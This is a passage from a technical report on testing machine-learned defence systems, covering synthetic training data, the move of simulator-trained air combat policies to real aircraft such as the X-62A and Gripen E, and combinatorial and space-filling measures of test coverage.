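Testing a classifier on data from a different generator than the one used for training is safer, provided the two generators have different errors. MOCEM and Salsa calculate echoes differently, so training on one and testing on the other could expose a classifier that depends on a fault in the calculation. But in the French study both used the same vehicle models, so a barrel with the wrong thickness would appear in both datasets. The outlines in the visible-light study could likewise carry errors from the 3D models into the generated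 images. A sensible test would use different vehicle models as well as a different generator, and would reserve a set of measured images not used to build the models or the generators.

### The US guidebook on synthetic data

The Department of Defense's February 2025 developmental testing guidebook uses the term "synthetic data" broadly, to cover simulator outputs, altered or blended real examples, and estimates that fill in missing values. It lists three main difficulties for testers.

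Testers need to know whether a component trained on synthetic data will work on real data. The guidebook suggests checking that real and synthetic data are statistically similar, for example with principal components analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of images varies. Very different results for real and synthetic images suggest a flaw in the generator. Similar results are weaker evidence that the generator is adequate, since a classifier may depend on a small detail that accounts for almost none of the overall variation. The guidebook also tells testers to watch during training for a growing difference between performance on real and synthetic inputs.

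Synthetic data also make it harder to trace a component's behaviour back to its causes, and the department requires AI in defence to be traceable. The guidebook suggests using explanation methods to compare which features matter most in real and synthetic inputs. This method, which is close to the approach in *Quantifying Fidelity*, can expose shortcuts such as relying on a thick gun barrel, if testers have real images for comparison.

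The remaining difficulty is accreditation. Testers may need to understand how the developers generated the data, and the simulator may need additional accreditation for this use. According to the guidebook, it is already hard to judge whether synthetic data are adequate for the mission in question, let alone for other missions and environments.

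## From simulated air combat to flight tests

The best-documented public case of a learned policy moving from a simulator to a military aircraft began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In the August 2020 final, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another at close range. The winning program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot who was also flying in a simulator, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). By December 2022, learned policies were flying a real F-16.

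### How the AlphaDogfight runner-up learned to fight

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail how a Lockheed Martin team trained the program that came second. Johns Hopkins APL built the contest's simulator around JSBSim, an open-source model of how aircraft fly. A policy received the state of both aircraft and set its own aircraft's ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. A match lasted at most 300 seconds, or 15,000 decisions.

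Nobody fired simulated bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres) and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

D = (3000 − d) / 2500

which falls from 1 at the shortest range to 0 at the longest. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet.

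A policy that starts with random control movements will almost never get an opponent into such a narrow cone, so it has hardly any rewards to learn from. The team therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as getting behind the opponent, and penalties for flying too low. Fighter pilots helped design the rewards and penalties.

The team trained three policies for different parts of a fight. One learned to hold a position behind the opponent that the opponent could do little to escape. Another went for close, damaging shots even if they exposed it to a counterattack, and the third preferred to keep scoring from any distance. A fourth policy, the selector, decided ten times a second which of the three should fly. All four learned by maximising a total of the form

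Σ (rₜ + αHₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at step t, Hₜ measures how widely the policy spreads its choices over the possible actions, and α sets the weight of this bonus. The bonus keeps a policy experimenting, so that it does not settle on the first tactic that works.

The policies trained against progressively harder opponents. They started with simple scripted aircraft and later faced 30 different opponents and copies of themselves, most often the ones they had trouble beating. Training took up to a month for each of the three fighting policies and up to a week for the selector.

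The finished program beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. By the failure-free formula, five straight wins show with 95% confidence only that the program would lose fewer than 45% of such matches. All five wins were against one pilot under the contest's rules.

### Advantages of the simulated cockpit

Those rules favoured the program. It received the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health, while a human pilot has to judge most of this by eye. The cone extends only one degree to either side of the nose, so a one-degree sensor error in the opponent's direction would put the opponent at the edge of the cone, even if the aim were otherwise perfect.

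Dangerous tactics also carried little penalty in the simulator, where a failed head-on attack meant only a lost match. The two shooting policies earned rewards for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and they learned to attack head-on.

More important for testing, Pope and colleagues found that when they moved the program to a different type of graphics processor, identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. Repeated 50 times a second, these differences sometimes reversed the result of a fight. The team suspected rounding in the hardware and fixed the problem by training with rounded inputs and outputs. If a difference of one millionth doubled every second, it would reach about 1 after 20 seconds. Real air and real sensors introduce differences far larger than one millionth, which is one reason live and simulated flights seldom match second by second.

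### The first flights on the X-62A

AlphaDogfight was a preliminary to DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began in 2019. ACE used the X-62A, or VISTA, for its flight tests. This two-seat F-16 has computers that can make it handle like other aircraft. DARPA had planned to fly the policies on smaller aircraft first but skipped that phase, and says this saved a year or more.

The X-62A made 12 flights in the first campaign, between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). These flights covered two programmes. AFRL's own policies flew the aircraft against a simulated opponent at long range, while ACE's policies, from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and Johns Hopkins APL, flew it in dogfights with simulated aircraft.

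In 2023 the X-62A flew against human-piloted F-16s. Kohler (2024) reports a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, written for the 412th Test Wing. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler does not report how many dogfights took place or who won them.

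### Checks before flight and limits in the air

Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how the company decided that a policy was ready to fly. Its policies fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of ever stronger opponents. Engineers then tested them in more detailed simulations and connected them to real aircraft hardware before flying them under supervision. A policy had to kill its opponent in more than 90% of the matches it began with an advantage and survive more than 90% of those it began at a disadvantage. The engineers also measured how smoothly it used the controls and how accurately it aimed.

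These thresholds are sensible for a first flight, but how much it means to pass them depends on which opponents are in the league. A policy may kill 95% of the opponents its developers thought of and still lose to a pilot who flies differently.

Testers can also run the policy in a second simulator at little extra cost, which may expose tactics that exploit errors in the first. *E2E-Fly* (2026), which presents a system for training small quadcopters, describes moving a policy unchanged from its training simulator to AirSim, which has different physics and more realistic sensors. It also describes testing the policy with hardware in the loop before flight. This is research on small drones, but defence testers could do the same as long as the two simulators do not share an aerodynamic model.

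Safety pilots on the X-62A could disengage the policy without relying on its software. According to Kohler, they never had to do so during the dogfights. If the aircraft had been flying straight at each other with a closing speed of 1,200 miles per hour, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, leaving a person little time to react. The flights therefore also relied on fixed limits. According to AFRL, the aircraft's automatic safety trip system let engineers fly an updated policy within hours. Shield AI says the conditions for breaking off a fight included descending below 10,000 feet and coming within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports five later flights that tested a run-time monitor on the same aircraft, although the monitor was supervising a human pilot.

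The limits also determined what the flights could test. The AlphaDogfight simulator allowed fights down to 1,000 feet, so the 10,000-foot floor excluded the lowest 9,000 feet of the contest's altitude range. The separation rule excluded ranges of 500 to 1,000 feet, where the contest's simulated gun did the most damage. Both limits are obviously right for a first test with people on board, but a clean record within them is little evidence of how a policy flies close to the ground or to another aircraft.

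The safety pilot also has to know when to step in. DARPA had test pilots fly L-29 training jets with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical reactions, to help gauge whether they trusted the AI to handle the dogfight while they did other work. A safety pilot who trusts the policy too much may intervene too late, while too little trust will lead the pilot to end fights that the testers wanted to observe.

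### What changed between simulation and flight

After the first flights, DARPA's programme manager reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results. The agency did not publish the size of these differences. Shield AI also acknowledges that simulation and flight did not match one-to-one. In the one example it gives, test pilots found that the policy closed too fast when it went for a gunshot. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, and the engineers added it to the training. A hypothetical version might allow 50 feet per second of closing speed for every 1,000 feet of distance, so an aircraft could close at 150 feet per second when 3,000 feet behind its target, but at only 50 when 1,000 feet behind. The company says precision and safety improved immediately.

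This may have been a fault in the reward rather than the flight model. A simulator can represent the aircraft perfectly and still train a policy that pilots consider reckless if the reward does not penalise recklessness. In that case, more accurate aerodynamics would not have helped, and comparing flight paths would not have revealed the problem. The pilots noticed it because they had to fly against the policy.

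Engineers revised the software between flights rather than waiting for the next formal test. They changed 100,000 lines over 21 flights, an average of almost 5,000 per flight. Kohler doesn't break the figure down, and many of the changes may have been to interfaces or safety functions rather than the policies. Even so, each flight tested a different version of the system. Frequent revision is a good way to improve a policy quickly, but it makes the policy's failure rate hard to measure.

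A test pilot criticised the realism of the flights in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025). At that point the X-62A used no real-world sensors and had not faced contested environments or uncooperative opponents. The programme had also fixed in advance what the policies could observe, which actions they could take, and what task they had to perform. These restrictions made transfer easier by keeping the flight tests close to the training.

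### Have Remy and the simulated missile

In late 2025, in a project the pilots called Have Remy, the X-62A flew with a policy that Lockheed Martin had trained to evade missiles. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that when the aircraft received a simulated warning of a surface-to-air missile, the policy manoeuvred it without any action by the pilot.

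Nearly everything else that is public comes from the manufacturer. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) claims billions of simulated training missions, more than 100 test points in flight, and "robust sim-to-real transfer". Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School defined the scenario, and the team tried the policy in a detailed F-16 simulator before flying it. The company does not say how closely that simulator matched the X-62A, or whether engineers ran the policy on the aircraft's own computer before the flights. It also gives no success rate or definition of success.

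Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* adds details from a briefing by OJ Sanchez, then head of the company's Skunk Works division. The policy pulled just under 6 g, right at the aircraft's limit, and stayed above the minimum speed, and no pilot had to intervene. These claims are about flying within limits. Because there was no real missile, any judgement about whether the aircraft would have survived depends on a model of one.

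Lockheed Martin's engineers fed flight data back into the simulation. The company says they could recreate the behaviour seen in flight, find the fault, and send an update to the aircraft within hours. The Aviationist found the company's statement unclear on whether the team did this once or repeatedly. Autonomy Global's account suggests they did it repeatedly, since it describes the team updating the software almost overnight after each batch of flights.

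Recreating a flight in simulation helps engineers find faults, but it is weak evidence of the simulator's accuracy if they adjusted the simulator to match that flight. Predicting the next flight is a better test. Lockheed Martin mentions monitoring algorithms that measure how well a policy's behaviour in the air replicates its simulated performance. The company has not released those measurements with its claim, though they are the kind of evidence an outsider needs.

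### Intercepts with a real sensor

In April 2026, in a project called HAVE HEAT, a Lockheed Martin policy on the X-62A used data from an infrared sensor pod to intercept a real T-38 jet, a step the earlier campaigns had left out. It made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that the Air Force and the company did not disclose the tests until 4 August.

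Previously, a target might have existed only as a data file, which kept sensor faults out of the test. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* defends this as ordinary engineering practice, because it lets a team examine one problem at a time. With the pod, the policy had to handle real noise and gaps in the data. The policy apparently received tracks the pod had already processed rather than raw images, so the tests did not show that a learned component could find the T-38 in an image.

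Lockheed Martin calls the intercepts successful but does not say how many the policy attempted. The company and the Air Force stress that ground testing took only three months. A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, put another developer's policy on the aircraft and tested stronger rules to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

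The Air Force is also moving beyond its single experimental aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base. The aircraft's core software is unchanged, but an added kit lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. More aircraft will allow more flights. The next programme will test several policies together at long range, and its outgoing manager acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in combat.

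### The Gripen E and uncrewed aircraft

In May and June 2025, Centaur, a learned policy from the defence company Helsing, controlled a Saab Gripen E, a Swedish fighter already in production, over the Baltic Sea. *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter* (Taylor, 2025) reports that Centaur learned long-range combat by reinforcement learning against copies of itself and flew less than six months after the project began.

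Accounts of these tests differ. EDR Magazine's *Saab achieves AI milestone with Gripen E* (2025), which carries Saab's announcement, describes all three as flights in which the aircraft gave control to Centaur. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that the first two took place "via a simulator" and that a pilot followed Centaur's commands in the third. The accounts may differ because Centaur faced simulated opponents on the first two flights. They agree that the third test involved a real Gripen D with a human pilot. According to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*, the Gripen E's own sensors supplied the target data, and Centaur cued the pilot to fire simulated weapons.

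Saab has since flown its own policy on the Gripen E. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* repeats Saab's claim that real flights validated the training, but does not give the number of flights or any results. Saab nevertheless expects the technology could enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether that timeline is premature.

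There is less public evidence for uncrewed combat aircraft. The Aviationist expects the first American drones that accompany fighters to take off, patrol along preset waypoints and return to base by themselves, with harder tasks such as evading missiles coming later. None of this requires a learned policy. Sanchez says Have Remy's policy could be moved to a drone. The drone would have no safety pilot, so its automatic limits would have to catch whatever the pilot would have caught. An operator on the ground might help, but the radio link could fail.

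*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) shows how hard it is to combine a learned policy with real perception. In flight tests, a small fixed-wing drone had difficulty keeping a moving aircraft in its camera's view. When an interception failed, the researchers could not tell whether the policy or the perception had caused the failure. They therefore replaced the real target with a virtual one and flew six engagements against a stationary target and eight against a moving one. The policy could intercept these virtual targets, and it moved the rudder rapidly back and forth as it had in simulation.

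The researchers also found that the policy had trained on 40 to 50 updates a second, while earlier flight tests had supplied only 10 to 20. At 10 updates a second, a policy that makes 40 decisions a second uses each update for four decisions in a row. Engineers can measure this mismatch on the ground, long before anyone needs to improve the aerodynamic model.

### Published measurements of the reality gap

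The fighter programmes have published almost no figures comparing simulation with flight, but researchers working with small drones have. *ASTER* (2026) reports results for a policy that was trained in simulation and then, without further training, flew a quadcopter carrying a suspended load around two tracks.

| Measurement | Simulation | Real flight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, single loop | 0.98 s | 1.34 s | +37% |
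| Time, double loops | 2.87 s | 3.14 s | +9% |
| Top speed, single loop | 3.83 m/s | 4.01 m/s | +5% |
| Top speed, double loops | 7.05 m/s | 6.63 m/s | −6% |

The differences in time were similar in seconds, at 0.36 on one track and 0.27 on the other. *ASTER* calls them slight, though one was 37%. It also takes the smaller percentage on the longer track as a sign of consistency, but a fixed delay somewhere in the real system could produce the same pattern. The choice of measure matters too, because top speed alone would suggest that the simulator was accurate to within 6%.

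*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compared several drone controllers on a sequence of position changes. One of its measures was the time-weighted error

∫ t |e(t)| dt

where e(t) is the distance from the commanded position t seconds after the start. An error that persists for eight seconds counts for much more than one that disappears after one. This measure was 35 to 60% worse in real flight for every controller, although all of them eventually settled on the right position in both settings. The comparison included a classical controller as well as learned ones, so part of the gap probably comes from the simulated physics and sensors rather than from anything peculiar to learning.

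Both results show that a policy can complete its task in the air and still perform much worse than predicted. An intercept, for example, may fail if the aircraft arrives a third later than planned. Neither result gives a correction factor for a fighter, which has different aerodynamics and far better instruments.

A simulated experiment suggests that tuning the conventional controller to each aircraft helps a policy transfer. In *BVR Sim* (2026), a policy trained only on an F-16 model controlled four other aircraft models against a fixed opponent. The policy chose the manoeuvres, and the controller turned them into movements of the control surfaces. The policy won 45.5% of its fights on average with a controller tuned to each aircraft, but only 13.2% with the F-16's controller settings. Testers therefore need to record the version of the conventional controller as well as the version of the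 policy.

### What the flight counts can support

Together, the campaigns are good evidence that a policy trained in a simulator can fly a real fighter through a bounded task, which was open to doubt before December 2022. The failure rate of such policies is still unknown, and could not be determined from the published counts even if every trial had succeeded. The table shows the result of applying the failure-free formula to each count at 95% confidence.

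| Campaign | Published count | Highest failure probability if all succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| ACE on the X-62A | 21 flights | 13% |
| Have Remy | 100 test points | 3% |
| HAVE HEAT | 27 intercepts | 10.5% |
| Centaur on the Gripen E | 3 flights | 63% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because developers changed the software during ACE and Have Remy, and trials on the same flight share weather, crew and aircraft. If each HAVE HEAT flight counted as one trial, the limit would rise from 10.5% to 31%. The figures would be even less relevant against an enemy trying to defeat the policy.

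Some secrecy is reasonable, since an adversary could exploit a list of failures. But the developers could give independent government testers a prediction for each test point before take-off, along with the software version and a definition of success. If the simulator predicted success at 95% of 100 independent test points, and an unchanged policy succeeded at 95 of them, the exact 95% confidence interval for the real success rate would run from about 89% to 98%. The simulator would then be unlikely to overstate the success rate in those conditions by more than about 6 percentage points.

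## Measuring how much of the operating space has been tested

If a policy succeeds at 95 of 100 test points, the result supports claims only about conditions like those the team flew in. Coverage measures how much of the operating space those conditions represent. The Department of Defense defines it as the spectrum of input conditions under which testers understand the system. It distinguishes this from code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. A single picture usually runs nearly all the code in an image classifier, so full code coverage is little evidence of how the classifier will handle the next picture.

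### Factors, levels and impossible combinations

Testers describe an operating space by choosing factors, which are conditions that may affect the result, and dividing each into levels. For the vehicle classifier, a team might pick vehicle type, distance, viewing angle, time of day, cloud, precipitation, ground, camouflage, speed and nearby traffic. If each of these ten factors has four levels, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

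The team then removes impossible combinations. For example, snow doesn't fall from a cloudless sky, and excluding this pair of levels removes 65,536 combinations, because the other eight factors could have taken any of their levels. If the team doesn't do this before choosing the tests, the plan will include scenarios that nobody can run, and dropping one of them also loses the useful combinations of levels it contained.

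Combinatorial coverage counts small combinations of levels, such as pairs or triples. For combinations of t levels, it is

CCₜ = (t-way combinations that occur in the tests) / (t-way combinations that are possible)

Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, work that the Pentagon's operational test office supported, illustrate the calculation with a dataset of four animals:

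| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | no | yes | ocean |
| Wolf | yes | yes | woods |
| Otter | yes | yes | ocean |
| Owl | no | no | woods |

Three factors with two levels each have 12 possible pairs of levels. The dataset contains 10, so its coverage is 83%. The two missing pairs are a hairy animal that lays eggs, such as the platypus, and an egg-laying animal that lives in the ocean, as most fish do. A tester who did not know about the platypus might have excluded the first pair as impossible and reported coverage of 10 out of 11, or 91%.

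### How the choice of factors limits the result

A team can raise its reported coverage by leaving out factors that are hard to vary. The classifier's ten factors, for example, form 45 pairs with 16 combinations of levels each, or 720 combinations in total. If the team's pictures cover all 720, it will report 100% coverage, even if every tank has its turret facing forwards. If the team had listed turret direction as an eleventh factor with four levels, there would have been 880 combinations, and the same pictures would have covered 760 of them, or 86%.

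Measured coverage also depends on how finely each factor is divided into levels. If "night" includes both a full moon and thick overcast, one test in moonlight counts for both. But finer levels create more combinations to test. Going from four levels per factor to ten raises the number of pairs from 720 to 4,500. The Department of Defense warns that coverage becomes harder to achieve when testers define inputs in too much or too little detail.

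Lanus and Freeman describe an experiment for finding out which factors matter. Engineers train a new classifier without any picture that contains a certain combination, keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same, then compare its performance on test pictures with and without that combination. For satellite pictures of aircraft, the resolution, type of landscape and time of day affected both precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real) and recall (the share of real aircraft that the classifier found). The season affected only recall, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. Checking all 720 pairs this way would mean training 720 classifiers, so a team would probably test only the factors it is unsure about.

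### How many tests full coverage takes

With ten factors at four levels each, there are 720 pairs of levels to cover. Each test contains 45 of them, one for each pair of factors, so covering them all takes at least 16 tests. Each test also contains 120 of the 7,680 triples, so covering all the triples takes at least 64 tests. Reaching either minimum would require that no combination occur twice, which is impossible with this many factors.

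Mathematicians call a set of tests that contains every t-way combination a covering array. The smallest possible size is generally unknown except for pairs of two-level factors, according to NIST, the US standards agency, but published results narrow the range:

| Ten factors of four levels | Combinations | Simple minimum | Smallest covering array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 720 | 16 | 21 to 24 tests |
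| Triples | 7,680 | 64 | 84 to 144 tests |
| All ten factors | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 tests |

*On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) puts the minimum for covering all pairs with seven four-level factors at 21 tests, so ten such factors need at least 21. In *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010) found an array of 24 tests for 12 four-level factors, which a team with ten factors can use by ignoring two columns.

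The tests in which the first factor has its first level must contain every pair of levels of the other nine factors, which takes at least 21 tests. The same is true for each of the first factor's other three levels, so covering all triples takes at least 84 tests. The upper limit comes from a 12-test array, listed by Colbourn and colleagues, that covers all triples of ten two-level factors. A team can write each four-level factor as two two-level factors and combine every test in this array with every test in a second copy. The resulting 144 tests cover all triples of the four-level factors, but only about 0.014% of the million full combinations.

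Twenty-four tests are few enough to fly live. The number of tests needed grows slowly as testers add factors, but quickly as they cover larger combinations or add levels. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists an array of 3,713 tests that covers all four-way combinations of ten factors with six levels each. Smaller arrays may exist, since Grömping's *Covering Arrays for Practitioners* cautions that NIST's ready-made arrays are sometimes substantially larger than the best known.

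### Whether only a few factors interact

Covering arrays efficiently find failures that depend on only a few factors, and it is reasonable to assume that failures in hand-written software are of this kind. If a program crashes whenever fuel is low and the radio is off, any test that combines the two will expose the fault, whatever the other settings are. *Improved Strength Four Covering Arrays with Three Symbols* (2015) reports that covering pairs and triples works well for several kinds of software, but cites a NIST study in which failures involved up to six parameters. Covering all six-way combinations of factors with four levels each takes at least 4,096 tests.

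Some evidence suggests that the premise also holds for learned components. Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*, gives two examples from road accidents. In one, a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, which involves two factors. In the other, sensors missed street signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of the rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun, which makes at least three. However, people explaining an accident tend to name the few conditions that stand out and may overlook others that contributed.

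A robot experiment provides better evidence, though it concerns training rather than testing. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) trained policies on different selections from 64 tasks, each made up of several subtasks. Policies trained on small selections did poorly on new tasks, even when the selections included every subtask instruction. Training on 16 tasks that covered all the relevant pairs gave 78.2% success on new tasks, while training on all 64 gave 78.6% success overall. Pairs seem to have been enough here, but according to the paper, longer tasks may require larger combinations.

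There is also good reason to doubt the premise, because a neural network adds up contributions from its whole input, so many mild difficulties may together cause a failure that no two or three of them would cause alone. Suppose each of the ten factors makes a tank harder to recognise by 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, depending on its level, and the classifier misses the tank when the total reaches 25. Eight factors at their worst levels add up to 24, so it takes nine to guarantee a miss. Of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, 2,893 (about 0.28%) cause a miss. If the team assigns the levels to the columns of its array at random, 24 tests have at most a 7% chance of including one of these combinations, and 144 tests have at most a 40% chance.

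Testers can reduce this risk by recording the classifier's numerical score as well as whether its answer was right. In the example, the score would fall steadily as conditions worsened, and a simple equation fitted to the results could predict the misses. Scores from real networks may not change so smoothly.

A learned component can also fail in only some of the cases that share a combination. If the classifier misses 30% of camouflaged tanks at dusk, a single test of that pair has a 70% chance of passing, and the pair will count as covered. Five independent tests would have an 83% chance of revealing the problem, but in a 24-test array each pair occurs only 1.5 times on average. Lanus and Freeman acknowledge that early coverage measures recorded only whether a combination was present, although how often it appears affects what a component learns. They describe the work on measuring frequency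 as preliminary.

### Comparing training, test and operational data

The same counting method can show how two datasets differ. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed comparing the data a component learned from with the data it will meet in use. If T is the new dataset and S the old one, the measure is

SDCCₜ(T \ S) = (t-way combinations in T but not in S) / (t-way combinations in T)

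A value of 0 means that the old dataset contains every combination in the new one, and 1 means that it contains none of them.

*ATTL*, by Ahamed, Aggarwal and colleagues, gives the example of a classifier that decides whether small satellite pictures from California show an aircraft. The pictures came with almost no description except the location, so the researchers derived 12 factors from the colours, such as the average amount of red, and divided each into three levels. Combining each of the 36 levels with the two possible answers gives 72 pairs.

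| | Southern California | Northern California |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 21,151 | 10,849 |
| Pairs covered, out of 72 | 60 | 67 |
| Pairs missing from the other dataset | 1 (2%) | 8 (12%) |

A classifier trained on the southern pictures was 98% accurate on southern pictures but only 92.2% accurate on northern ones. A classifier trained on the northern pictures showed no drop on southern ones, even though its training set was only half as large. This result is consistent with the difference in coverage, but it is the opposite of what one would expect from the number of pictures. However, this is a single comparison between two datasets, and colour averages only roughly represent whatever features the classifier relied on.

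Ahamed and colleagues then used the gaps to choose more training data. They added northern pictures that contained a combination missing from the southern set, and compared the result with adding the same number of pictures chosen at random. Each figure comes from three training runs.

| Northern pictures added | Accuracy, chosen by gaps | Accuracy, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 94.2% | 94.1% |
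| 395 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 879 | 97.1% | 96.2% |

The comparison slightly favours choosing pictures by gaps. The researchers removed the added pictures from the test set, so the gap method took out the pictures with the most unfamiliar combinations and left an easier test. In the middle row, this could explain the method's whole advantage if the classifier trained on randomly chosen pictures would have got nearly half of the 395 removed pictures wrong. That seems a lot, so the method probably helped, though perhaps by less than the table indicates. Scoring both classifiers on the same reserved pictures would show how much.

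Lanus and Freeman similarly report that, in an experiment with handwritten digits, classifiers did better on test images whose combinations had all appeared in training than on images with new ones. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes the measures used in this work.

Comparing datasets also addresses a common objection to combinatorial coverage, that most conceivable combinations never occur in natural inputs. A team can compare test pictures with pictures from recent operations without listing every conceivable combination. The most useful figure for deciding whether to field the classifier is the share of operational combinations missing from the test data. The share missing from the training data helps predict where accuracy may fall, but testing may show that the classifier still copes with those conditions.

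Operational recordings can also show that the testers' list of conditions is incomplete. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a study of learned route planners for cars, describes two measures from earlier research on automated vehicles. One is how much of the operating space the recorded drives cover, and the other is how much of the recorded driving fits the testers' scenario categories. If 8% of an air force's recorded flights fitted none of its categories, for example, its testers would know that the categories were incomplete. But they would not learn about conditions missing from the recordings.

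### Space-filling designs

Altitude and speed have no natural levels. If testers divide the altitude range into four bands and fly once in the middle of each, they assume that the policy behaves similarly throughout each band. Space-filling designs instead spread the runs across the whole range.

The Latin hypercube is a common way to spread test runs across the operating space. For N runs, testers divide each factor's range into N equal strips and place exactly one run in each strip. Suppose they have 16 runs to cover altitudes up to 8,000 metres and a range of speeds. A four-by-four grid tests only four altitudes, 2,000 metres apart, and may miss a 1,000-metre band in which the policy always fails, whatever the speed. A Latin hypercube tests 16 altitudes, one in every 500-metre strip. The faulty band must contain at least one complete strip, so at least one run will fail.

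Under this rule, all 16 runs could still lie on a diagonal, from low and slow to high and fast, which would leave low, fast flight untested. Testers therefore generate many such designs and choose one that keeps the runs far apart, for instance the one with the greatest distance between its two closest runs.

Spreading the runs well becomes much harder as the number of factors grows. Suppose each run represents all conditions within 10% of each factor's range on either side of it. Covering the whole space then takes 25 runs with two factors and 5¹⁰, or almost 9.8 million, with ten. For spaces with many factors, the Department of Defense suggests dividing the space into parts, combining factors that vary together, or taking larger samples. Testers can also choose each run based on earlier results.

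### Likelihood and consequence

Covering arrays and space-filling designs treat rare and common conditions alike. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) used combinatorial rules to select pictures and found that the selection was not representative: it was spread roughly evenly over the listed properties, and it resembled the training data less as the rules moved from pairs to four-way combinations. Such a test set is useful for finding weaknesses, but the share of failures in it is not the failure rate in service.

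To estimate that rate, testers have to weight each condition by how often it occurs:

R = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where wᵢ is the share of missions flown in condition i and pᵢ the failure probability there. Suppose 90% of missions take place in clear weather, 9% in snow by day and 1% in snow at night, and the classifier fails in 1%, 5% and 50% of them respectively. With equal weights the average would be about 19%, but the expected failure rate is 1.85%.

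The harm a failure causes may also change the priorities. If a failure in snow at night does ten times as much harm as the others, because friendly troops are nearby and hard to see, that condition accounts for 79% of the expected harm despite making up 1% of missions. In war, the share of missions in each condition is also the least certain part of the calculation, since an enemy may choose to attack on snowy nights to exploit this weakness. It therefore makes sense to keep two sets of tests, one spread evenly across conditions to look for weaknesses and the other drawn in realistic proportions to estimate the failure rate.

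### Coverage inside the network

All these measures describe the inputs, whereas testers of conventional safety-critical software mostly check that their tests have exercised the statements, decisions and paths in the program's code. According to Kuhn, life-critical aviation software has to meet a strict criterion of this kind, which testers cannot apply to neural networks.

Neuron coverage, which the 2017 testing tool DeepXplore used, was an attempt to fill the gap. A neuron is one of the small calculating units in a network, and counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. With N neurons, the measure is

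NC = (neurons whose output exceeds the threshold in at least one test) / N

The analogy between neuron coverage and code coverage is weak, because a line of code often has a recognisable purpose, such as handling a failed sensor, but a single neuron usually has none. Neuron coverage can also approach its maximum after only a few tests. If every picture activated a random tenth of the neurons, 50 pictures would cover more than 99% of them, even if they all showed the same valley in summer. In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues reported experiments that cast doubt on whether neuron coverage is a meaningful guide to testing. Kuhn calls it an indirect measure with no clear relation to accuracy and recommends measuring coverage of the input space directly.

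Another approach uses the network's internal outputs as coordinates in a feature space. Pictures that the network processes similarly lie close together, and testers look for operational pictures that have no test picture nearby. Ahamed and colleagues used a version of this to compare the Californian datasets. For every picture, they recorded how strongly the network's early layers responded and summarised the responses as a histogram. They then measured the difference between two histograms φ and ψ with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, added up in both directions:

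Σ φ(x) log(φ(x)/ψ(x)) + Σ ψ(x) log(ψ(x)/φ(x))

The symmetric Kullback-Leibler divergence, which sums the divergences in both directions, is zero for identical histograms and about 0.88, using natural logarithms, for the two-part histograms (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). The researchers counted a northern picture as a gap if no southern picture was within a chosen threshold of it, and they added each such northern picture to the training data.

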